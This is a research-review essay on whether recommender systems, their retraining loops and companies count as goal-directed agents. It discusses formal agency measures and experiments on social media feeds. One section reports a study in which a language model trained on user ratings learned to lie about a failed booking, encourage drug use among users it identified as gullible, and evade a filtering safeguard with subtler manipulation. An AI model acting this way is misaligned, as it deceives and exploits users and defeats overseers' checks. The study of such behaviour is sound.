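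Later proposals share the difficulty of choosing a baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in a single step and in total. Somebody still has to decide what the person would have become otherwise, which according to the paper depends on culture and stage of life. Users may also defend themselves, but only if they notice the influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that people who notice it and watch less can limit how far their opinions move.

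### A reminder to go to sleep

Russell told the senators that outsiders couldn't test his hypothesis at scale because the companies were too secretive. One of China's largest short-video platforms had run a relevant experiment the year before, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For a week in the spring of 2022, the platform promoted clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. Between one and five in the morning, the ranking software gave these clips a small bonus for a randomly chosen tenth of users, until the user had received one of the clips.

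In a sample of 200,000 people, about 18% of those in the promoted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the feed had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders produced the missing data, and the feed then offered more celebrity entertainment.

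This is good evidence that a deployed recommender can turn an attempt to reduce use into an increase without anyone planning it. The effect is surprisingly large, given that the bonus put at most one clip, usually under 30 seconds long, in front of each person. The result is weaker evidence for Russell's claim, because Russell thinks feeds create tastes that suit them, whereas on Luo and colleagues' account the feed exposed a taste that people already had. The two are hard to separate in practice, because someone who watches more celebrity videos after seeing one may have discovered an old interest or acquired a new one. The feed also did not restore use that the campaign had reduced, since use never fell.

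Luo and colleagues recommend longer experiments that track how the algorithm responds as well as how users do. This is sound advice for an auditor, but a team that launched whatever raised engagement over two months would have kept the sleep reminders for the wrong reason.

### Chat assistants that train on approval

The question comes up again with language models, because companies can train them on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations, but within a few rounds it was doing harmful things that earned better ratings. For example, it told a user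 that a failed flight booking had succeeded, and it encouraged users in a therapy-style chat who wanted to take drugs.

In one version, only 2% of the therapy users were gullible enough to reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their background details and gave everyone else suitable advice. The problem would barely show in an average over all users, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed it too. Williams and colleagues evaluated the highest-reward version of the model because, they note, a developer would choose that one, and this choice is a small outer loop.

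The therapy chats lasted only one exchange, so the model couldn't change a user first and benefit later. Instead, it exploited weaknesses users already had. Another set of conversations comes closer to Russell's mechanism. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, since real people who try smoking don't reliably rate a chatbot more highly afterwards, but it shows a model influencing users' behaviour to get better ratings later.

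The attempts to stop it are more revealing. Mixing safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The urn model of predictive policing never developed a way around its filter. Here the training selected for approval, and when the filter blocked one way of getting it, the training sometimes produced another. By the amended version of Beer's maxim, approval was a purpose of the training process.

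These results all come from simulated users, and evidence about real ones is only beginning to appear. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalized assistant gradually moves people towards what suits its developer and then appears to be serving their wishes, but it reports no actual case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of policy, money and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how far it changes what people believe and do. This separation is useful because manipulative tactics may fail, and a model may also change minds by honest argument. Neither measure shows whether training on users' ratings produced the behaviour.

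Once training stops and the weights are fixed, a user's approval no longer changes the model. A flattering assistant may keep flattering users after flattery stops winning their approval. It will find another way to win approval only if it can adapt within the conversation or if somebody trains it again. For a model that can't adapt within a conversation, repeated training therefore does the steering, and the company decides whether to retrain the model and which ratings to use.

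## Where formal tests of agency draw the boundary

The four positions disagree about three things. The first is whether the agent's boundary, if there is an agent, lies around the platform and its users, the company, or the learning algorithm. The second is why a platform seems to resist change. It may be correcting its course towards a goal, as a hospital does when it finds a new supplier, or an old pattern may persist because nothing has disturbed it enough. The third is whether the loop adapts by itself, through retraining and automatic tests, or identifiable people adapt it, such as the managers who choose the metric and the lawyers who read a new law.

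Only evidence from real platforms can settle the disputes about resistance and about who adapts. The boundary depends partly on what counts as an agent, and several groups of researchers have tried to define agency precisely enough to test for it.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

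Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left.

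Kenton and colleagues express "had time to learn" mathematically. Their ordinary variables describe a single trial, including which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it ate. They pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The slipperiness of the ice, the usual place of the cheese and the mouse's decision rule are all mechanism variables. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, changes only an ordinary variable, and the mouse can't respond. Moving it in every trial changes a mechanism variable. If the mouse's decision rule then changes too, the mouse is adapting to the consequences of its actions.

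A further test identifies the goal. The mouse also adapts to the slipperiness of the ice, which could be because it cares where it stands or only because its position affects whether it gets food. The experimenter can distinguish these by breaking the link between position and food, for instance by handing out cheese at random. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means. In general, something is a goal if the system still responds to it after the experimenter removes its further consequences, but stops responding when the system's own actions can't affect it.

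Kenton and colleagues prove that, under demanding assumptions, this procedure finds the right agents and goals. Agents must always choose the best option open to them, the experimenter must be able to change every mechanism at will, and separate agents can't share a goal. When a person and a robot assistant have the same goal, the procedure merges them into one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. It would presumably do the same to a manager and a piece of software that both pursued watch time.

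### Thermostats and frozen models

Under this definition, a thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because it behaves the same way when connected to a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and counts as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues treat trained software in the same way. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, a policy learned by reinforcement generally won't change when its actions start to have different effects. Training would have produced a different policy if the actions had had those effects then, so the agent is the training process. They consider this insight important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Under List's conditions, in contrast, even a thermostat by itself can be an agent.

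In a hypothetical feed, a recommender chooses which of two video clips to show. Viewers watch clip A for an average of four minutes and clip B for three, so the trained recommender shows A. An experimenter can then make one lasting change at a time.

| What changes | Frozen model | Model with retraining | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| B starts to hold viewers for five minutes | Keeps showing A | Switches to B | Switches to B |
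| Advertisers stop paying for watch time and pay for purchases | No change | Keeps maximizing watch time | Changes the metric |
| Viewers feel worse, but watch time and revenue stay the same | No change | No change | No change |

If the boundary includes only the frozen model, there is no agent inside it. If it also includes the retraining, there is an agent whose goal is watch time, and it keeps pursuing that goal after watch time stops earning money. If it includes the managers as well, the goal is revenue, and watch time is a means to it, like the mouse's position on the ice. People who disagree about whether "the algorithm" pursues watch time or money may have drawn different boundaries.

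The last row holds only because the example assumes that managers act on revenue alone. Real managers may care about their viewers or fear a lawsuit, and then the company would respond. The definition doesn't settle whether a particular company would, which is a question of fact.

The systems inside these boundaries also adapt at different speeds. Retraining can take minutes, while managers may take a year to give up a metric. An experimenter who waited only a week would see the retraining loop adapt but not the company.

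It is also not always obvious what counts as frozen. Suppose the model's inputs include each clip's average viewing time over the past hour. When B improves, the model will switch to B even though its weights haven't changed. One could say that the model has adapted, or that it has applied the same fixed rule to new data.

Simple loops can meet the definition fairly easily. In the urn model of predictive policing, swapping the crime rates of the two areas would eventually swap the patrols, so the urn seems to pass an informal version of the test, with recorded crime as its goal. However, when the areas are identical, the urn drifts to an arbitrary mix of patrols, which a system choosing the best option would have no reason to do.

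### Putting the viewers inside

Cristianini and colleagues would draw the boundary around the platform and its viewers together. With that boundary, the first row of the table no longer works as a test, because a change in how viewers react to B happens inside the agent.

Changing what advertisers pay for would still work as a test with the viewers included in the system, because advertisers are outside it. But the managers would be the ones to respond, and their response would reveal the same goal as for the company alone, which is revenue, so adding the viewers doesn't help to explain anything.

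The definition doesn't rule out larger agents, though. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common way of training software, in which one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action and another, the actor, takes whichever action the critic rates highest. The critic is scored only on the accuracy of its predictions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, neither of which has reward as its goal. A coarser model that leaves out the critic's predictions is also accurate, but it contains a single agent that pursues reward. Many feeds have a similar structure, with a component that predicts how long people will watch and a rule that shows the videos with the highest predictions.

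Researchers have only begun to work on when such a merger is justified. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes between the goals and the abilities that can emerge in a group of AI agents, and holds that a group's goals depend on those of its members. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) approaches the problem in causal terms. It objects that earlier work on swarms and other collectives either measured emergence without a criterion for collective agency or applied only to particular domains. The social-machine view needs such a criterion because viewers and the platform want different things.

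In 2021, Tom Everitt and others proposed that a recommender should maximize predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions would come from a model of the user's opinions before the recommendation, so the recommender would seem to gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues later found a gap in this argument. Companies usually build such models from past clicks, and recommendations had already influenced the people who clicked. If people began to react to recommendations differently, the data would change, then the predictions, and then the recommendations. The system as a whole would be adapting to the way it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign of goal-directed influence.

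This supports Russell's concern only if the boundary includes data collection and training. Someone who inspected only the recommender's objective would miss the problem, as they would miss the influence that an outer loop can select for.

### How much of a goal

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put a number on the matter instead. They start from Dennett's intentional stance and ask how well a suspected goal predicts what a system does. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

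MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of the average, under π, of Σ [ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here π is the system's policy and U is the goal an observer suspects it has. At each decision, the system has information s and chooses d from n options. The sum runs over all its decisions. The policies π′ are hypothetical, and for each level of success at U, one of them reaches that level while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. The observer takes the π′ that best predicts the system's actual behaviour and subtracts a random guess's predictive score from that policy's score.

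Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best π′ also does so 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50. The figure for a coin toss is −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score zero.

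This improves on the standard that Cristianini and colleagues use, under which any feed that gets more clicks than random selection has clicks as a goal. The score also depends on the number of options. A feed that always picked the video the viewer would watch longest out of 1,000 would score ln 1,000, or about 6.9, for a single choice. Easy goals give lower scores because more policies would achieve them anyway. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, even perfect policies scored lower for reaching it.

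MEG would also give a score of 0.69 to a mouse that always ran away from the cheese, because the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly once the sign is reversed. Anyone who used MEG on a feed would have to check whether the feed was raising or lowering watch time.

A more serious limitation applies to platforms. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system will score at least as high for pursuing the intermediate outcome as for pursuing the later one. If recommendations affect revenue only through watch time, the feed will score at least as high for watch time as for revenue, whatever the company cares about. Records of normal business therefore can't show which of the two the feed is pursuing. An experimenter has to break the link between them, as in the second row of the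 table. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might distinguish a system's true goals from goals that merely happen to fit its behaviour.

To calculate a feed's MEG score, researchers would need a record of the data the model had on each viewer, the videos it could have shown and the one it showed. They would also have to test other policies on real viewers, since MEG can't be computed from past records alone. A platform could do this with a small share of its traffic, but outsiders would need its help.

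Researchers could then repeat the measurement for other boundaries, treating launches as the outer loop's decisions and changes of metric as the managers' decisions. They would have much less evidence, because a model makes an enormous number of choices, the outer loop makes far fewer, and managers seldom replace the main metric. Three choices between two metrics could give a total score of at most 2.1, less than a single choice among 1,000 videos could give. The measure is therefore weakest for the managers, whose goals are the most disputed.

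### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a competition between two explanations. One explanation treats the system as an agent that pursues some goal, more or less competently. The other treats it as a device that follows a reactive rule, such as "turn right at a wall". If an observer starts out with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives

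P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the system's outputs, given its inputs, averaged over a list of possible goals. M_d is the same probability averaged over a list of possible rules.

The method was tested on a triangle moving round a grid with walls and coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, the method still classed it as an agent, because a triangle following a simple rule would have been very unlikely to reach it at all. The method classed the triangle as a device when it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. It also classed a randomly moving triangle as a device, with a probability of 92%, although neither the agent nor the device explanation fitted its movement well.

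The most useful case for thinking about platforms is a triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched goals. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have classed it as a device. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes, the evidence that it was an agent became overwhelming. Similarly, an observer who assumed that YouTube had one fixed goal might have been baffled by its switch to watch time.

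This method and the causal test can give different results. Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which picks good Go moves without looking ahead. Its weights are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts a great deal. They think this is a strong reason to treat the network as an agent, even though its weights are frozen. A ranking model with billions of weights might qualify for the same reason. Kenton and colleagues object that the method is based only on what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent that wanted to stop the water.

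The thermostat is a borderline case here, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". Collaborative filtering may be borderline too, since the rule "show people what similar people chose" and the goal "get clicks" are also similar in length.

This method needs only inputs and outputs, which a platform has in plenty, but writing fair lists of goals and rules is difficult. The method also assumes that the system has been clearly identified from the start. Researchers could apply it to the model, the launch process and the company in turn to test whether each looks like an agent, but the results wouldn't determine which boundary to prefer.

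### When people are in the loop

If an engineer must approve each new version of a feed, does that make the system more of an agent or less? For Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, the answer is less. They avoid a strict definition and list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, when people give the system a goal without telling it how to reach the goal
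- directness of impact, when its actions affect the world without a human in between
- goal-directedness, when it acts as if someone designed or trained it for a measurable objective
- long-term planning, when its decisions depend on one another or look far ahead

By this standard, YouTube's experimenting software gained agency when Gemini agents took over most of the work, and it would gain more if engineers stopped reviewing the results. Kenton and colleagues count an engineer who retrains a model as part of the adaptive process. On their account, a system without such a process may not be an agent.

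The two accounts are compatible because they describe different things. Chan and colleagues ask how much an algorithmic system does by itself, so they place the engineer outside the boundary, as a check on the system. They want to counter the belief that developers fully control what they build, and they insist that calling software agentic shifts no responsibility away from people. Kenton and colleagues ask whether anything within the boundary adapts, and they allow the boundary to include people.

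A reviewer lowers the software's agency only if the reviewer sometimes rejects a version with better numbers. An engineer who approves every such version is, much like the officers in Critch's story about retaliation, following a rule that a short program could carry out. To find out which kind of reviewer a company has, an auditor could count how many such versions its engineers have rejected and read their reasons.

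*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) has a similar list for systems built on language models: independent operation (working without continuous human oversight), rigid preferences, and persistence. A persistent system keeps pursuing its goal by trying other approaches when its first one fails. Persistence is close to the amended version of Beer's maxim, and it requires more than having an objective.

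Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the causal definition and come closer to Cristianini and colleagues' view. They say a system has functional agency if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. They exclude thermostats, which can't adapt in this way. But they argue that AI agents, people and their surroundings can have a collective agency greater than that of any of the AI agents alone.

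A platform's outer loop does well on these conditions. A ranking model mostly stores correlations between viewers and clicks, while an A/B test measures what happens when the company changes something. Miehling and colleagues rank knowledge about the effects of interventions above correlation, so the loop has a better model of outcomes than the software inside it. It is less clear that this helps the social-machine view, because Miehling and colleagues give a special role to the person who sets the task and put other people in the environment. In a feed, managers and engineers set the task, and viewers would presumably be part of the environment.

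### Whether the boundary is only a choice

Kenton and colleagues admit that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes. In their example of a thermometer, researchers can reach different conclusions without any of them making a mistake. A researcher who models the blueprint, the instrument and the accuracy of its readings will find that somebody chose the blueprint to get accurate readings. One who leaves out the blueprint will find that somebody chose the instrument for that purpose, and one who leaves out accuracy will find that the purpose of the blueprint was to produce that instrument.

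Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this to agency in general. They take four conditions from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame.

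Their arguments take the conditions one at a time. When a person feels their way with a stick, an observer may count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the choice of causal variables, as Kenton and colleagues found. Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change. The same choice arose with the frozen model and its hourly averages.

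The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues say that a formal proof is still to come. It is more convincing about boundaries and adaptation than about goals, because only some goals help us predict the behaviour of the system we attribute them to. For example, saying that a rock wants to be taken for a rock doesn't help us predict anything about it. Abel and colleagues accept usefulness as a possible way to choose a frame, though they would say that adopting that criterion is also a choice.

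Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure such as MEG records how well a formal model fits a system and can't be considered an objective measure of the system's goals. One reason is that a goal can always be described more specifically. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or something to eat, and the goal of a feed that raises watch time may be to raise it specifically among people advertisers want to reach. An experiment can distinguish any two of these goals by testing a case where they conflict, but there will always be other candidates.

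They also point out that MEG was made for a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically. With two mice in the grid, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. This is a problem for platforms, because creators study the feed and change their videos to suit it. A score that treated the supply of videos as fixed could easily be wrong.

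Looking inside a system may not reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which is evidence against reading goals from raw weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead combines tests of behaviour in altered environments with probes of a model's internal activity before and after it reasons. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents. But simulated viewers react as their programmers have decided, which was also the main weakness of the simulated feeds.

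Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject the idea that agency depends on the observer's frame. In a two-sentence reply to Abel and colleagues, they argue that if it did, agency would be a property of the perspective rather than the system, and could not be an objective feature of anything.

One proposed test classifies systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to inputs and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the system's own past activity changes the rules. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. A frozen ranking model would be in one of the lower classes, and one that is retrained would be in Class III.

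The result for the ranking model still depends on whether the boundary includes the retraining, so the proposal doesn't remove the need to choose a frame. The classification is unclear even for thermostats. Kagan and colleagues list the classical on/off thermostat as an example of Class I and the "bang bang" thermostat as an example of Class II, although "bang bang" is usually another name for on/off.

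Agency, like speed, can depend on the frame of reference and still be objective. A passenger in a moving train has a speed of zero relative to the seat and 100 miles an hour relative to the track, and anyone can measure both. Researchers likewise choose whether to ask about the model, the loop or the company, and an experiment can then show whether it adapts, and to what. The worry that this choice makes agency subjective seems exaggerated.

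One could still object that a real agent shouldn't need anyone else to draw its boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that if separating a system from its surroundings takes an outside agent, an infinite regress follows, since something must also have separated that agent from its own surroundings. This objection favours the company, which largely draws its own boundary by deciding whom to hire, signing contracts and keeping a payroll. A platform and its viewers don't jointly draw a boundary in this way, although the platform's terms of service come a little closer.

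### An experiment on a real platform

Researchers would have to change the consequences of a real platform's actions to settle the boundary for it, and then control which parts of it could respond. They might start by persuading advertisers, or a fund that compensated the company, to change how they paid in some randomly chosen countries. For a year, payment there would depend on how viewers rated their month on the platform instead of on watch time. The company would have to know this from the start, because a system can't adapt to a change it can't detect.

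The researchers would then divide those countries into three groups. In the first, managers and engineers could respond however they liked. In the second, managers and engineers would leave the metric and the launch rules alone while automatic retraining continued. In the third, the company would also freeze the model, so only viewers and creators could adapt.

If the feed shifted towards better-rated videos only where managers were free to act, the agent that pursues revenue would have to include the managers, as List and Pettit would expect. If retraining alone kept raising watch time after this stopped bringing in revenue, the loop would have watch time as a goal in its own right. To test the social machine, the company could remove autoplay in the frozen countries and see whether viewers and creators brought watch time back without help from the software. Even if they did, researchers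 would have to check that people weren't just pursuing their own wishes, as the teenager and the parents do in the model of policy resistance.

Another comparison would test whether the learning algorithm steers its users. The company could train one copy of the model in the usual way and another only on viewers whom the feed had never served before, so the second copy couldn't benefit from changes the feed had caused. It would then compare what the two copies recommended to the same people. If the usual copy tended to recommend videos that made people easier to predict later, and the other didn't, that would be good evidence for Russell's claim. Both copies would have to learn from equally detailed records, or the difference might only reflect how much data each had about its viewers.

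A clear response in any of these tests would be more informative than a failure to respond. Managers who knew that the old payments would return after a year might wait, so the test could miss an agent that responds slowly. Countries are also imperfect units of comparison, since the same executives oversee operations in all of them and may copy what works in one to the others. Changing payments at a single platform can't test the sceptics' view that competition would force any management to behave the same way. That would require changing its rivals' payments too.

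## What experiments show when a feed is changed

No platform seems to have let outsiders run such a trial, but researchers have changed feeds in simpler ways, both in simulations and on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X. Many of these changes achieved less than reformers had hoped, which can look like resistance.

Feeds can be hard to change for several reasons. Users may keep the opinions they already hold and the accounts they already follow. The reform may be too weak. Or something may be actively correcting for it, such as a retrained model or a team of engineers trying to restore the old numbers. Only active correction suggests a goal. Similarly, a room may stay warm after someone opens a window in winter because the walls still hold heat, the window is open only a crack, or a thermostat has turned up the boiler. An observer couldn't distinguish these explanations from the room's temperature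 alone and would also need to check how much gas the boiler was using.

### A simulated network that stays divided

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small social network with 500 simulated users. Each user was a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing a person whose age, income, party and interests came from a large American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a random user, who could post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody, so each user got about 20 turns. The timeline had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular ones from strangers. Larooij and Törnberg ran the simulation five times.

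They measured political division with the E–I index:

E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

E is the number of follows that cross party lines and I is the number that stay within a party. The index is −1 if everyone follows only their own party and +1 if everyone follows only the other party. It averaged −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a party.

They measured inequality in follower counts with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between two users' counts divided by twice the average count. It is zero if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one person has them all. The result was 0.83. The average user had 6.9 followers, so two users picked at random differed by about 11 on average. The most popular user in a run had about 200. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship would account for about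 1% of the variation in follower counts. In one of the five runs, the correlation was practically zero.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms. A chronological feed, which showed strangers' latest posts instead of their popular ones, reduced the Gini coefficient for followers to 0.51 and the largest following to 56. But it didn't reduce political division, and it strengthened the link between extremity and influence. They suggest that extreme posts stand out more when the other posts are neutral, but didn't test this.

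Another reform promoted "bridging" posts, which software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, scored highly for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. This moved the E–I index to −0.74, meaning about 87% of follows were still within a party. It also weakened the link between extremity and influence, but made attention slightly more unequal by concentrating it on a few high-scoring posts. Demoting heavily reposted material reduced only the inequality in attention. Showing people more posts from the other party, hiding follower counts and hiding biographies all made little difference.

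Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media. People repost what provokes them, reposts determine who gets noticed, and those who get noticed gain followers who repost them again. Their claim that the problems arose without any recommendation algorithm is a little too strong, because a fixed rule filled half of every timeline with popular posts. Removing that rule cut inequality by more than a third. But the simulation had no ranking model that learned, no engineers running tests and no managers with a target. Nothing in it measured the division between parties or responded when the division changed. We therefore can't conclude from the persistence of the problems in the simulation that a feedback loop defends a goal.

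Weak reforms could explain some of it. The four that changed the ranking affected only the five posts from strangers, so a user who followed only fellow Democrats would still have got half of every timeline from them. Larooij and Törnberg, however, regard their reforms as stronger than anything a real platform would adopt. The follow lists may also have preserved early divisions. The study can't separate these explanations because it compares finished networks instead of following one network before and after a reform. One test would be to delete every follow list halfway through a run. If the division grew back, the simulated users' own choices would be recreating it.

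### How closely simulated users match people

The simulation also assumes that language models follow and repost roughly as people do. Two other models produced similar patterns, but all three might exaggerate how partisan a typical Republican or Democrat is.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones to find out how a platform could get people to engage with reliable news. Their 13,835 simulated users, also run on GPT-4o-mini, each went through 20 rounds. In each round, they saw 40 real posts from X and could like, comment, repost or follow.

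| Feed | News actions per round | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two added, shown as if celebrities had posted them | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added near the top | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues took their human data from an earlier experiment in which Yu and colleagues nudged YouTube's recommender towards news. For both the human and the simulated users, Li and colleagues divided the rise in news as a share of what users did by its rise as a share of what they were shown. This ratio was 1.36 (16.29/11.99) for the human users. For the simulated users, it was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

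This is encouraging, but the match is less close than it looks. The people were watching videos on YouTube, while the simulated users were liking and reposting on X. The two-post version also matched the human results best, even though the rise in news in the human feeds (12 percentage points) was closer to the rise in the four-post version (9.9 points) than in the two-post version (4.9 points).

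No human experiment supports the large effect of moving news to the top, and it may partly be an artefact of the simulation. In the unchanged feed, 70% of the simulated users' actions went to the first three of 40 posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll. The model received the whole feed as one long text, and models often use some parts of a long text more than others. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the effect.

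Li and colleagues checked their simulated effects against a human experiment. Their simulation can show whether a stronger intervention has a larger effect, but not whether a feed returns to its old state, because the program drew each feed afresh and a user's likes didn't change what came next. Larooij and Törnberg did simulate a feedback loop, but they didn't check the effects of their reforms against a human experiment.

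### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known field experiments took place during the 2020 American election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) moved a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes didn't change significantly.

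Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Participants also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which is consistent with competing platforms absorbing some of the viewing that a reformed platform loses.

A second experiment cut the content 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes. A third experiment hid reshared posts. Iyer reports that users saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but became neither more nor less polarized. This result is relevant to Larooij and Törnberg's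 diagnosis but doesn't refute it, because the diagnosis is mainly about how networks grow.

In these experiments, the feeds stayed changed throughout, so there is no evidence here of a feed returning to its old state. But people's opinions hardly moved. A plausible reason is that the treatment was weak, since politics is a small part of what most people see on Facebook and three months is a short time to change someone's politics. Opinions formed earlier may also have persisted.

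The experiments changed only a few people's feeds, so, as Iyer notes, people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter users felt worse about the other party after reading tweets chosen for engagement than after reading the latest tweets from accounts they followed. They add that ranking may also influence people indirectly by changing what others choose to post. If writers produce more hostile posts because ranking favors them, moving one reader to a chronological feed won't reverse the increase.

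Active correction was unlikely to occur in these experiments because Meta was helping to run them and held the treatment fixed. A null result therefore can't show whether Meta's engineers or models would normally have counteracted the change.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that moved people both on and off an algorithmic feed, whereas the Meta experiment on chronological feeds only moved them off one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the people recruited for the study were using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two for about seven weeks and paid them to stick to it. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

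Turning on the algorithm increased engagement and moved people's views on policy and current events to the right. The overall shift was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The shift was concentrated among Republicans and independents. Turning off the algorithm had no significant effect on these views. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility between parties.

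| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Holds negative views of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

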